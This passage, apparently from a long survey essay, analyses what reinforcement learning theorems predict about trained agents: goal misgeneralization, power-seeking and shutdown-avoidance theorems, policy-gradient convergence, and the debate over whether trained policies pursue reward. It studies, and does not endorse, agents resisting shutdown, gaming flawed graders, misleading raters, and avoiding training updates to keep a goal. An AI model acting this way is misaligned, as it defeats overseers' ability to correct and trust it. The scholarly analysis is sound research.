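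Vafa and colleagues found a related pattern in networks trained on records of Othello games. When these networks learned a new task, they tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. Predicting a legal move doesn't require telling those boards apart. This result is compatible with the experiment in which an Othello network represented the board and used that representation to choose moves, because a network can represent something without relying on it when it learns a new task.

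The input format caused part of the failure with orbits. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so the network had to learn from the data which intervals were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and stopped small errors from building up by adding noise to the past positions during training.

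Their networks learned different descriptions of orbits depending on how many past positions they received. From the internal activity of a network that received the last 100 positions, Liu and colleagues could read off the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998 (1 is a perfect fit) and the force with an R² of about 0.9. For a network that received only the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The 100-position network had learned something like Kepler's geometric description, and the two-position network something like Newton's description in terms of force.

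Kepler's approach also gave better long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. Lower loss on these data therefore favours a network that predicts orbits without using forces. If the task family included spacecraft that fire their engines, whose paths stop being simple ellipses, a network would have to model forces to do well. A selection theorem for that family would therefore require the network to model something that training on orbits doesn't require.

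### World models in current language models

These networks were small and learned from a single kind of data, so their failures are weak evidence about today's language models. Tests of language models have also gone out of date quickly. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved all their seating puzzles but was inconsistent on partly solved ones. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often accepted different further clues. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people did better than five leading models on 43 small grid worlds.

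Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People could solve all the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, one common failure was that a model understood the effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole.

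By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the test set-up also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its notes described the games in a compact, code-like shorthand. When it could also run programs, it wrote models of each game and, in one case, a tool to check its predictions against what happened. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar change to the set-up that tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

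For selection theorems, results like these are better evidence than a low training loss, because they measure performance on a stated family of tasks whose best possible score is known. They also support Lampinen and colleagues' point, since the model learned the rules of each game by experimenting. But the family is narrow, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and developers can practise on public games of the same kind. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also suggests that the same network can meet a theorem's conditions in one set-up and miss them in another, so the conditions have to be checked for the whole agent, including its memory.

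Current models are less reliable when they have to write down the rules of a world exactly. In November 2026, *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* compared programs that five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote to model games. Of the 134 programs that passed the basic checks, only 28 had exactly the right structure. The main error was adding structure that the reference version didn't have.

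### Goals outside the training environments

A training distribution can also leave open what a policy will aim for. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right, so going for the coin and running to the end of the level earned the same reward. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

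They then found that placing the coin at random in about 2% of the training levels was enough to make the failure much less common, even though an agent that always ran to the end would have missed the coin in at most 2% of those levels. Gradient descent could act on this small shortfall in reward, which was absent from the original training.

Brown and Young studied such ambiguities more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents in small mazes that each contained one goal object, such as a red cross. An agent would earn the same reward whether it went for red things, crosses or any object. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others had a second stage of training with a new goal. In total, they trained 108 agents for three million steps per stage each.

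The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They ran each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects 100 times. The objects included a colour and two shapes that the agents had never seen.

The agents' choices were consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, then predicted that the agent would prefer the higher-scoring object in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, they were right about 90% of the time. Circular preferences, like those of Gustafsson's professor, would have made such predictions fail. Yet training had never rewarded consistent choices between objects, because each training maze contained only one. So selection against exploitable preferences, the cause one would expect from the coherence theorems, can't explain the consistency.

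Earlier goals also affected later ones. In Brown and Young's model of this process, an object's value is its colour's value plus its shape's value, and training on an object raises both until the sum reaches a target, say 1. Suppose colours and shapes are equally easy to learn and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a black cross, its value starts at 0.5, and training splits the missing 0.5 equally, which raises "cross" to 0.75 and "black" to 0.25. The agent now values a black cross at 1 and a red cross at 1.25, so it would choose the red cross even though its latest training rewarded only black crosses.

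The real agents learned shapes more easily than colours, and crosses most easily, so the full model also estimates how easily agents learn each feature. To test it, Brown and Young added agents whose training mazes had included a second, unrewarded object, bringing the total to 298. In 88% of clear cases, the model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer. A version that considered only the last stage of training was right in 77%, and one that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87%. For these agents, the choice of training goals therefore mattered much more than their order. The experiment used one training run per agent and one type of network, and the preference for shapes probably depends on the type of network.

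### Randomized environments

Developers can broaden a training distribution by randomizing an environment's dynamics, the rules that determine how it responds to actions. For instance, the wind or friction might differ between episodes, and the agent can't see which setting it has been given. Doing well can then require the agent to infer the setting from experience and remember it, as in Yamin and colleagues' maze with swapped controls. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) show that this often isn't necessary, because the agent's current situation may already reveal the setting.

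They measure "predictive headroom", which is how much the best possible loss on the next state would fall if the predictor also knew the hidden setting. This is the mutual information I(θ; s′ | s, a), where θ is the hidden setting, s′ the next state, s the current state and a the action.

Suppose a wind pushes the agent one cell to the left or right at every step. If both directions are equally likely, knowing the wind's direction lowers the loss by 0.69. But after drifting for a while, the agent will probably be on the side that the wind blows towards. If its position makes one direction 95% likely, knowing the direction lowers the loss by only 0.20. Once the agent reaches the wall on that side, the strength of the wind towards the wall also makes no difference, because the agent can't move any further.

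Smirnov and colleagues ran 5,000 episodes of random actions in an 8-by-8 grid with winds of random strength and direction. Knowing the wind would lower the loss by 0.87 when averaged over all positions and actions, with every wind equally likely, and by 0.62 at the positions the agent visited. The benefit fell to 0.08 after they accounted for what each position revealed about the wind, so a predictor with no memory could do almost as well as one that knew the wind. In another version, actions failed at a hidden rate of up to 90%. Knowing that rate would lower the loss by about 0.06 on all three measures, because the rate made little difference to the next state.

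Moving the agent to a random position every two steps, while leaving the wind unchanged, raised the headroom from 0.08 to 0.72. The agent's position then revealed much less about the wind, so remembering earlier steps could improve predictions more. The researchers didn't train any policies, and a trained agent would visit different positions from one that moves at random. They recommend that benchmarks report the headroom along with the range of settings, because a wider range doesn't reliably increase the headroom.

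## Applying results about optimal policies to partly trained networks

Training usually stops short of the optimum because developers run out of time, money or useful data. But many theorems that people use to predict the results of training are about optimal policies. The best known are the power-seeking theorems, which some researchers have taken as a reason to expect advanced AI systems to resist shutdown.

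The idea behind these theorems is instrumental convergence, which Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes roughly as the view that many kinds of agents will find power useful for achieving their goals and will therefore pursue it. A theorem about optimal policies can show that power is useful, but whether a trained network pursues it depends on the training.

### Counting reward functions

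Suppose Pac-Man stands at a fork in a maze. If he goes left, a ghost catches him and the game ends. If he goes right, he can reach either of two other endings, a cherry or an apple. The agent's reward depends only on which ending it reaches, and the rewards for the three endings are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each ending is then equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right with probability 2/3.

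*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this that doesn't need random rewards. If the reward is 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple, an optimal agent goes left. If we swap the rewards of the ghost and the cherry, it goes right. Going right is optimal in four of the six ways to assign these three numbers to the endings. In general, for any reward function, if the options on one side include a copy of those on the other, at least as many reassignments of the rewards favour the larger side as favour the smaller one.

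The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Its most widely applicable form concerns agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent cannot leave, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

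Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the best total reward an agent can get from s onwards, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. E is the average over reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state that leads to one ending has a power of ½, and a state with a choice of two endings has a power of ⅔, which is the average of the larger of two draws.

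In a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) concluded that since most goals conflict with ours, an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. Inferring such a probability from a share of reward functions requires two more assumptions. One is that the agent's reward function is typical. The count gives every reassignment equal weight, but as Turner and colleagues point out, developers usually try to specify a good reward. A developer who wanted Pac-Man to meet the ghost would choose from the one-third of cases that favour going left.

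The other assumption is that training finds the optimal policy. If a network always turns left, it never encounters the fruit on the right, so the rewards there can't change its behaviour. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that in complex environments "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal", but expected their main conclusions to generalize.

### Policies that are only nearly optimal

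For the fork, we can calculate how much of the result still holds when the policy is slightly worse than optimal. Suppose the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent accepts any ending within δ of the best. If the ghost's reward is x, going left is unacceptable when the better fruit's reward is more than x + δ, which has probability 1 − (x + δ)² for x below 1 − δ. Averaging over x, we find that ⅔ − δ + δ³/3 of reward functions require going right and (1 − δ)³/3 require going left.

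| Allowed shortfall (δ) | Must go right | Must go left | Can go either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 17% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 4% | 75% |

With a shortfall of 0.2, fewer than half of all reward functions rule out going left. When a reward function allows either direction, the theorem doesn't determine which one the policy takes. That depends on the policy's state before training and what it learned during training.

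The result is more robust to a shortfall when one side has many more options. With 100 endings on the right, the best of them is almost always worth close to 1, and going left still means a shortfall of more than 0.2 for 79% of reward functions. However, the shortfall has to be small at this particular fork, which a low average regret over many tasks doesn't guarantee.

### Retargetability

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. It treats an agent as a procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and assigns a probability to each outcome. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if rearranging the parameter can turn every choice of A into a choice of B.

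Suppose each parameter setting that leads to A can be rearranged in n ways that lead to B, and no two of the resulting settings are the same. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. At Pac-Man's fork, n is 2 because we can swap the ghost's reward with either fruit's.

The condition covers some very poor agents. For example, an agent that always picks the ending with the lowest reward also goes right in four of the six cases. But the condition rules out an agent that goes left regardless of the rewards.

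To apply the theorem to a trained network, we treat the whole training run as the procedure, which takes a reward function and produces a trained policy. The theorem then requires that changing the reward changes what the trained policy does. Turner and Tadepalli test this idea on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for treasure elsewhere has no effect on what it learns. Its training is therefore not retargetable away from that room.

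Suppose a better algorithm can also explore three nearby rooms. The first room contains a key, and one of the others contains a sword. If the key gives more reward, the trained agent may stay in the first room, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for thorough exploration, to be even more retargetable. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since an algorithm is useful partly because developers can direct it to many tasks.

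The theorem's prediction about survival also depends on what the rewards are assigned to. Suppose the player has five possible first actions and will die unless it chooses to climb down a ladder. If the reward depends only on the first action, four fifths of reassignments favour one of the other actions, all of which lead to death. If the reward depends on what the player sees much later, most reassignments favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more places.

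Retargetability extends the result to imperfect training, but the conclusion is still a count of reward functions, each weighted equally. A highly retargetable training run could still produce an agent that accepts shutdown if the developers chose a reward that leads to this.

### Goals compatible with training

Developers don't pick rewards at random, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) keeps the training reward fixed and counts the goals an agent could have learned from it. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in the states it visited during training is optimal. In the CoinRun experiment, the set included both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, because the coin was always at the end of the level in training.

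Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to different states. The agent never visited the shutdown state or these other states in training, so swapping their rewards doesn't affect whether a goal fits the training data.

Suppose a compatible goal gives shutdown a reward of 5 and a certain room a reward of 3. The agent could keep returning to the room, and after discounting, its visits would together count as 1.5 visits. The room is then worth 4.5, so the agent prefers shutdown. If we swap the rewards, the room is worth 7.5 and shutdown 3, so the agent avoids shutdown. If there are n rooms like this, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals with a preference favour avoiding shutdown. With nine rooms, that is 90%.

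This is the probability that a trained agent avoids shutdown only if the agent has learned a goal, acts optimally on it in the new situation, and had that goal drawn uniformly at random from the compatible set. The proof also assumes that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives enough weight to the future, and that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. Krakovna and Kramar list most of these as simplifications for later work to relax. If the developers include shutdown in training, its reward can no longer be swapped, so the proof doesn't apply.

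The assumption of a random draw is the hardest to defend. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, a model based on agents' training goals and how easily they learned each feature predicted 88% of their clear preferences between objects. If training had drawn goals at random from the compatible set, many of those predictions would have been no better than chance.

Even a moderate bias in training can reverse the conclusion. Suppose nine of ten compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, but training is 20 times as likely to produce the tenth as any one of the others. The chance that the agent avoids shutdown is then 9/29, or 31%. A bias against the tenth goal would raise it above 90%.

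Counting also gives the wrong answer in ordinary machine learning. Of all the functions that correctly add a thousand pairs of four-digit numbers, nearly all give wrong answers for most of the other 100 million or so pairs. Yet networks trained on about a thousand examples can learn to add pairs they haven't seen. Gradient descent strongly favours some functions over others, so predictions about a trained network have to take this into account.

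Turner later rejected using these theorems to predict how trained systems behave. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post about the theorems, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected to its unrealistic picture of what reward does in reinforcement learning, but wrote that the work on retargetability treated reward functions more realistically.

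*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a less negative conclusion. It finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but argues that the claim may have little predictive value, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its goals. The claim has more predictive value for agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

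### How long policy gradients take to reach the optimum

None of these results shows that training gets close to the optimum. For a policy stored as a table of logits and trained with exact gradients, a separate theorem does. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that for a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.4, the shortfall after t steps is at most

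5 / (c² · t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. They also proved that this probability never falls all the way to zero, so the shortfall eventually disappears. If three actions start out equally likely, c is ⅓ and 4,500 steps are enough to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01. If the best action's probability has been as low as 1%, the same guarantee takes five million steps.

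Training is often much faster than guaranteed, but a bad starting point can make it very slow. Mei and colleagues compare two starting points for three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The worst action starts with a probability of 94% in both. If the best action starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the best action's probability passes 95% within about 100 steps.

If we exchange the two small probabilities, the second-best action becomes the most likely first, with a probability of over 98% by step 250. The best action's probability later falls to a low of about 0.4%, and doesn't overtake it until around step 7,600. The average reward stays between 0.89 and 0.91 from about step 250 to step 7,000, so someone watching it would reasonably think training had finished. But the policy still has a normalized regret of about 10% and almost never takes the best action.

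Mei and colleagues also proved that a bonus for choosing actions more randomly greatly speeds up convergence, but the policy then converges to one that is still partly random.

The delay can be far longer when an action's benefit comes only after many more steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a chain of states in which the best action at each state depends on what the agent does at other states. Until the agent has learned to act well at those other states, the best action has a lower expected return than its alternatives, so training makes it less likely. By the time its expected return becomes higher, its probability is so low that the gradient hardly increases it.

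The delays compound along the chain. Each state takes at least about as long to learn as the state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If the second state takes 1,000 steps, the fourth takes about 32,000, the sixth 5.6 million and the eighth 13 billion. Overall, getting the average shortfall down to 0.07 takes at least

(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps, where S is the number of states, η the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. This holds even though each state has at most three actions, all actions start out equally likely, and the gradients are exact.

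The natural policy gradient avoids this problem because it doesn't multiply an action's update by its probability. The number of steps it needs doesn't depend on the number of states, and grows only polynomially with how far ahead the agent has to look. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why PPO and TRPO, two widely used algorithms related to the natural gradient, work well in practice. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes another remedy, a penalty that keeps probabilities away from zero, which reduces the number of steps to a polynomial.

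Li and colleagues designed their chain to be hard, so typical environments may be much easier. But both theorems concern tabular methods, and neither shows that a neural network will reach the optimum. In a network, states share parameters, so learning in one state can speed up learning in another or interfere with it.

### When the best action is too rare to learn

With exact gradients, even an extremely rare action gets a small update at every step, but in real training a network learns only from the actions it samples. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this limitation in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using a text game whose optimal policy they could calculate.

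In the game, the player has to open a locked chest using a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but for some chests the lock has changed and only the hammer works. If 5% of chests have changed, the probability that a chest is one of them after k failures with the key is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 · 0.2ᵏ)

This probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last attempt, the hammer is better if the probability is above 44%, so the player should try the key twice and then switch. The researchers tested the models on nine such pairs of obstacle and tool, which they call rules.

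Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a simulated player that switched tools with a probability equal to its belief that the lock had changed. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. The researchers then trained the models with a simple form of GRPO, rewarding them for leaving the room within a step limit. These rates changed to 10% and 77%, both closer to the optimal policy. On new problems, this training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the optimal policy.

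The result was very different when switching was rare from the start. The researchers made new sets of training games in which most players kept trying the key until it was too late for switching to matter. When at most one in 232 decisions after two failures was a switch, none of the 90 reinforcement learning runs learned to switch. Training reduced the probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

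At intermediate levels, most runs learned to switch tools for either all nine rules or none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for only some. In one run, the model never tried switching on one of the rules during training, but its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned to try the other tool in general, which helped it on rules where the right action was too rare to sample.

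The researchers could predict, before a run began, how likely the model was to learn to switch. GRPO learns from groups of attempts at the same problem, and the model learns to switch from a group only if at least one attempt in it switches and wins. When the original model's behaviour implied about ten such groups over the whole run, the chance of learning to switch was one in ten. The chance rose to one in two with about 35 groups and nine in ten with about 80.

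This explains why larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. Suppose the model makes 102,400 attempts, 5% of the chests have changed, and an attempt at a changed chest has a 1% chance of switching and winning. With four attempts per group, there are 25,600 groups, of which 1,280 involve a changed chest, and about 50 of those should contain a success. With 256 attempts per group, there are 400 groups, of which 20 involve a changed chest, and about 18 of those should contain a success. In the experiment, nine of ten runs learned to switch with groups of four, but only one of ten did with groups of 256.

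More training made the rare switch learnable. In the setting where one in 232 decisions was a switch, 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times as much training, almost exactly the number the researchers had predicted. Repeating problems also helped, but restarting from the original model reduced the chance of success because it discarded earlier progress.

The models had at most 85 million parameters and played a single kind of game. The figure of 35 groups is specific to this setting and changed with the learning rate and the optimizer. But across 910 further runs with 12 changes to the training method, the number of successful groups always predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems. A similar estimate could help test the bridging premise for other behaviours. If a theorem requires low regret on tasks that need a certain behaviour, developers can estimate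 how often the original model would succeed using that behaviour and how many successes the training budget allows.

### Equal rewards and different starting points

Even a policy with the highest possible training reward can depend on where training began. Geodesic's toy models, which earlier showed how an agent can learn to cheat, also cover differences in what leads an agent to act. In these models, a policy is a mixture of three patterns of thinking. One usually fails at the task. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, do equally well in training, but the misaligned one behaves differently in new situations. As in Barzdukas and colleagues' mixture of strategies, training changes the probability of each pattern as if the pattern were an action.

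Suppose the ineffective pattern always fails in training, while the aligned and misaligned patterns always succeed. The ineffective pattern starts with a probability of 90%, the aligned one with 6% and the misaligned one with 4%. If we train with exact, plain gradients until the success rate reaches 99%, the aligned pattern grows to 91% and the misaligned one to 8%. If we swap the starting probabilities of the aligned and misaligned patterns, their final probabilities also swap.

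The reward follows the same curve in both cases, so developers can't tell from it which pattern is becoming dominant. But in new situations where only the aligned pattern leads to the right action, one policy takes that action 91% of the time and the other 8%.

With small samples, chance can also decide the result. If the two successful patterns start equally likely, exact gradients keep them equally likely. In Geodesic's simulations of the corresponding case with actions, random sampling favoured one or the other early on, and runs from the same starting point ended with very different mixtures of the two. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation.

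Geodesic cautions that these models don't prove that the same thing happens in language models. Barzdukas and colleagues produced a similar effect in a language model, but they had built the competing strategies into it.

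## Whether trained policies pursue reward

Suppose a developer trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin, and presses a button to record a reward each time it succeeds. After long training, the robot earns nearly all the available reward. If someone then leaves the button within reach, the robot might press it and ignore the rubbish. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that nothing in how such systems learn makes this the default result. Many people writing about AI safety had expected a sufficiently intelligent robot to press the button, and a standard textbook encourages that expectation by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal.

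The essay calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without task completion to task completion without reward. This definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. Earning a lot of reward is not enough to meet it. While the button is out of reach, tidying is the only way to get the reward, so the robot's record looks the same whether or not it is a reward optimizer.

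### What reward does in an update

REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, lets the network act for an episode, adds up the reward R, and then changes the parameters by

Δθ = η · R · Σ ∇log π(a|s)

The sum runs over every action a in the episode, paired with the situation s in which the network chose it. The sum gives the direction that makes those actions more likely, and R only sets how far the parameters move in that direction. A reward of 3 moves them three times as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 doesn't move them. Most versions first subtract the average reward from R, as in the coding example. In the usual set-up, the network never receives R as an input.

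Turner's argument starts from this rule. If the robot gets rubbish into the bin in 20% of its early episodes, each success strengthens the computations that produced it, such as recognizing a wrapper and moving the arm towards it. These computations deal with wrappers and bins because the robot had to tell them apart to act correctly, which it could do without representing the button.

If the robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button in each episode, it has only a 0.1% chance of pressing it at all in a million episodes. Until it does, training can't reinforce pressing for the reward that pressing brings, because no reward multiplies a gradient that points towards pressing. Training could still make pressing more likely indirectly, through parameters that pressing shares with other actions.

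Later the robot may become intelligent enough to learn what the button does. It can then predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often in future. Turner questions why it would treat this as a reason to press, since its decisions still come from the computations that training has strengthened, and those lead it to put rubbish in bins. He proposes replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the everyday word suggests a treat the robot must want.

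Turner allows that some agents will become reward optimizers. When someone eats pizza with friends, the reward in their brain strengthens the thoughts that led them to do it. Those thoughts may have been that the shop is close and the company will be good. If the person was instead thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, they gradually come to care more about reward. The most direct route to a reward optimizer therefore starts with an agent that already makes some decisions for the sake of reward.

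The same rule works against the conclusion if the robot does try the button. If one press records a reward of 100, the update is 100 times as large as the one for a tidy floor, and the robot could soon learn to press the button instead of tidying. Turner proposes keeping the button away from the robot until it understands how pressing would change it. A robot that cares about tidying could then foresee that pressing would make it stop tidying, and refuse. Theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy would rule out this refusal, but Turner argues that they assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive.

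### The two claims and their scope

Turner's essay makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is a prediction that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value their reward signal for its own sake as their main goal, though Turner expected them to have weaker, secondary desires for reward. The second is that a reward function is not a kind of utility function, because it produces a series of changes to a network rather than ranking outcomes by how good they are.

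A reward's effect depends on the current state of the network. In a table of logits, the update to a sampled action's logit includes the factor 1 − π(a), where π(a) is the probability of the action under the policy. This factor is 0.001 if the policy already takes the action 99.9% of the time, and 0.9 if it takes the action 10% of the time. The same reward for the same result therefore changes the logit 900 times as much in the second case. Developers also reward intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves, such as picking up a wrapper, because this speeds up learning.

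Evan Hubinger, who had co-written an earlier paper on the gap between a training objective and a learned one, commented on the essay that developers often do design reward functions as objectives. His co-author Chris van Merwijk thought the disagreement was mostly about words, since one can call reward an objective without supposing that the trained network shares it. This seems right for selection theorems, which use reward to score a policy. The score can measure regret whether or not anyone calls it a utility function.

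A note that Turner added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. Model-free methods adjust the policy directly from the rewards that followed its actions, without learning to predict the results of actions and planning with those predictions. Turner originally suggested that the key lessons hold generally, though the choice of algorithm might matter for the prediction about what agents value. Turner also acknowledged not yet having analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers now train most of the systems that people worry about.

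### Ringer's version

Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restated the argument for readers who pictured reinforcement learning as training a dog with biscuits. The dog likes biscuits, learns that sitting brings them, and sits to get more. A network in training has no such experience. If it were conscious, it would wake up without memories in an environment, act for a while, lose consciousness, and wake up again slightly altered. In Ringer's alternative analogy, a breeder asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the rest. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog ever received a biscuit.

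Comparing training to dog breeding makes it easy to see why the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, but breeding selects on outcomes, while a policy gradient edits a single network. A closer comparison is a surgeon who adjusts one dog's brain every night after watching a recording of its day. Unlike a breeder, the surgeon can strengthen the particular steps that led the dog to sit.

Ringer also goes too far in concluding that, because the model doesn't see the reward, its learned goal will obviously be something other than getting more reward. Agents can aim at things they never observe. A student who knows what examiners like can write an exam answer to please the examiner without ever finding out the mark.

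Deception is also still a danger in Ringer's version. If human raters approve of answers that mislead them, training makes misleading answers more common, even in a model that doesn't have approval as a goal. Training could also give a model an internal goal that usually goes along with approval, and the model might then deceive people to achieve it. Ringer thinks people who speak of models "wanting reward" conflate these two routes.

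### The search for high-reward policies

An obvious objection is that reward is the target of the training procedure, which exists to find policies that earn more of it. In the comments on Turner's essay, Richard Ngo suggested speaking separately of the algorithm's target and the policy's target, and complained that the essay's title blurs them. Developers also target reward, as the title of *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* suggests, by changing methods and settings until it goes up. None of this contradicts Turner's claim about what the policy pursues, but it does count against a looser reading of the slogan, that the reward function gives little information about what training will produce.

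Turner replied that selecting for something doesn't in general produce agents that pursue it. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of one's genes in later generations, but people mostly pursue food, company and status. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward, such as reaching the end of the level in CoinRun.

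Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, raised a more damaging version of the objection. He argued that reward and task completion almost never match perfectly, so a policy that understands its situation and picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will earn more reward than one that tries to complete the task. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can nearly always gain a little reward by working out which answer the rater will like. On this view, gradient descent directly favours policies that think about reward.

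The replicator equation shows what conditions this argument depends on. Suppose a grader rewards only proper task completion on 95% of tasks and only something else on the other 5%. A policy that reasons about the task earns an average reward of 0.95, and one that reasons about the grader earns 1. As in the experiments with Alice and Bob, these are two strategies in a mixture. The table gives the time until the grader-focused strategy makes up half the mixture, using exact gradients. As before, times for the two methods can't be compared.

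| Starting share of grader-focused strategy | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92 | 1,080 |
| 0.01% | 184 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001% | 276 | 10 million |

If the grader were perfect, both strategies would earn 1 and the share would never change. Christiano's point is that with even a small flaw, the grader-focused strategy eventually wins. But under the plain gradient, the time this takes grows in proportion to how rare the strategy is, and real training samples only a limited number of episodes. If nothing in the network resembles grader-focused reasoning at the start, training has no such reasoning to reinforce, even with a flawed grader.

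Much of the debate under the essay was about this starting share. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input, grows curious about the number and wonders whether to try to increase it. Even if the agent decides not to, training could then push it towards deciding to try. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had led to the essay, replied that a policy gradient doesn't account for the rewards of actions the agent hasn't tried, so if the agent never answers "yes", training won't reinforce that answer.

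Pope's reply is correct for a table of separate actions but weaker for a network, because learning in one situation changes a network's behaviour in others. Christiano pointed out that GPT-3 began training with no understanding of what words mean, and gradient descent produced that understanding. Turner later edited the essay to remove the suggestion that reward only strengthens computations that already exist. Turner also held that supervised learning is different, because it supplies an exact gradient towards the right output instead of depending on which actions the agent tries.

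Turner had another reason to expect the agent to keep its first goal. An agent that training has taught to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, might learn of a blueberry worth 100 at the end of a maze. If it understands how it is trained, it can predict that eating the blueberry would trigger an update that makes it seek blueberries and collect fewer raspberries. It therefore stays out of the maze and never receives that update. Jacob Cannell objected in the comments that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the reward, and that existing planning algorithms would go for the blueberry. This objection is convincing for agents that plan with estimates of future reward, but it doesn't settle what an agent would do if it planned with some other learned value.

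Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might learn, would have softened Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily". *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* weakens the claim in the same way. Christiano's objection doesn't refute this weaker version, because it shows a pressure towards reward-focused policies but not that training must have produced one by the time it stops.

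### Networks that learn to respond to reward

The essay's claim can fail even if it is limited to model-free methods, because a model-free method can train a network that itself learns from rewards. The pseudonymous writer Gwern illustrates this with two levers, only one of which usually gives a reward. If REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs while the left lever is the rewarding one, the network learns to pull left. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left even though it gets little or no reward, so reward clearly isn't its target.

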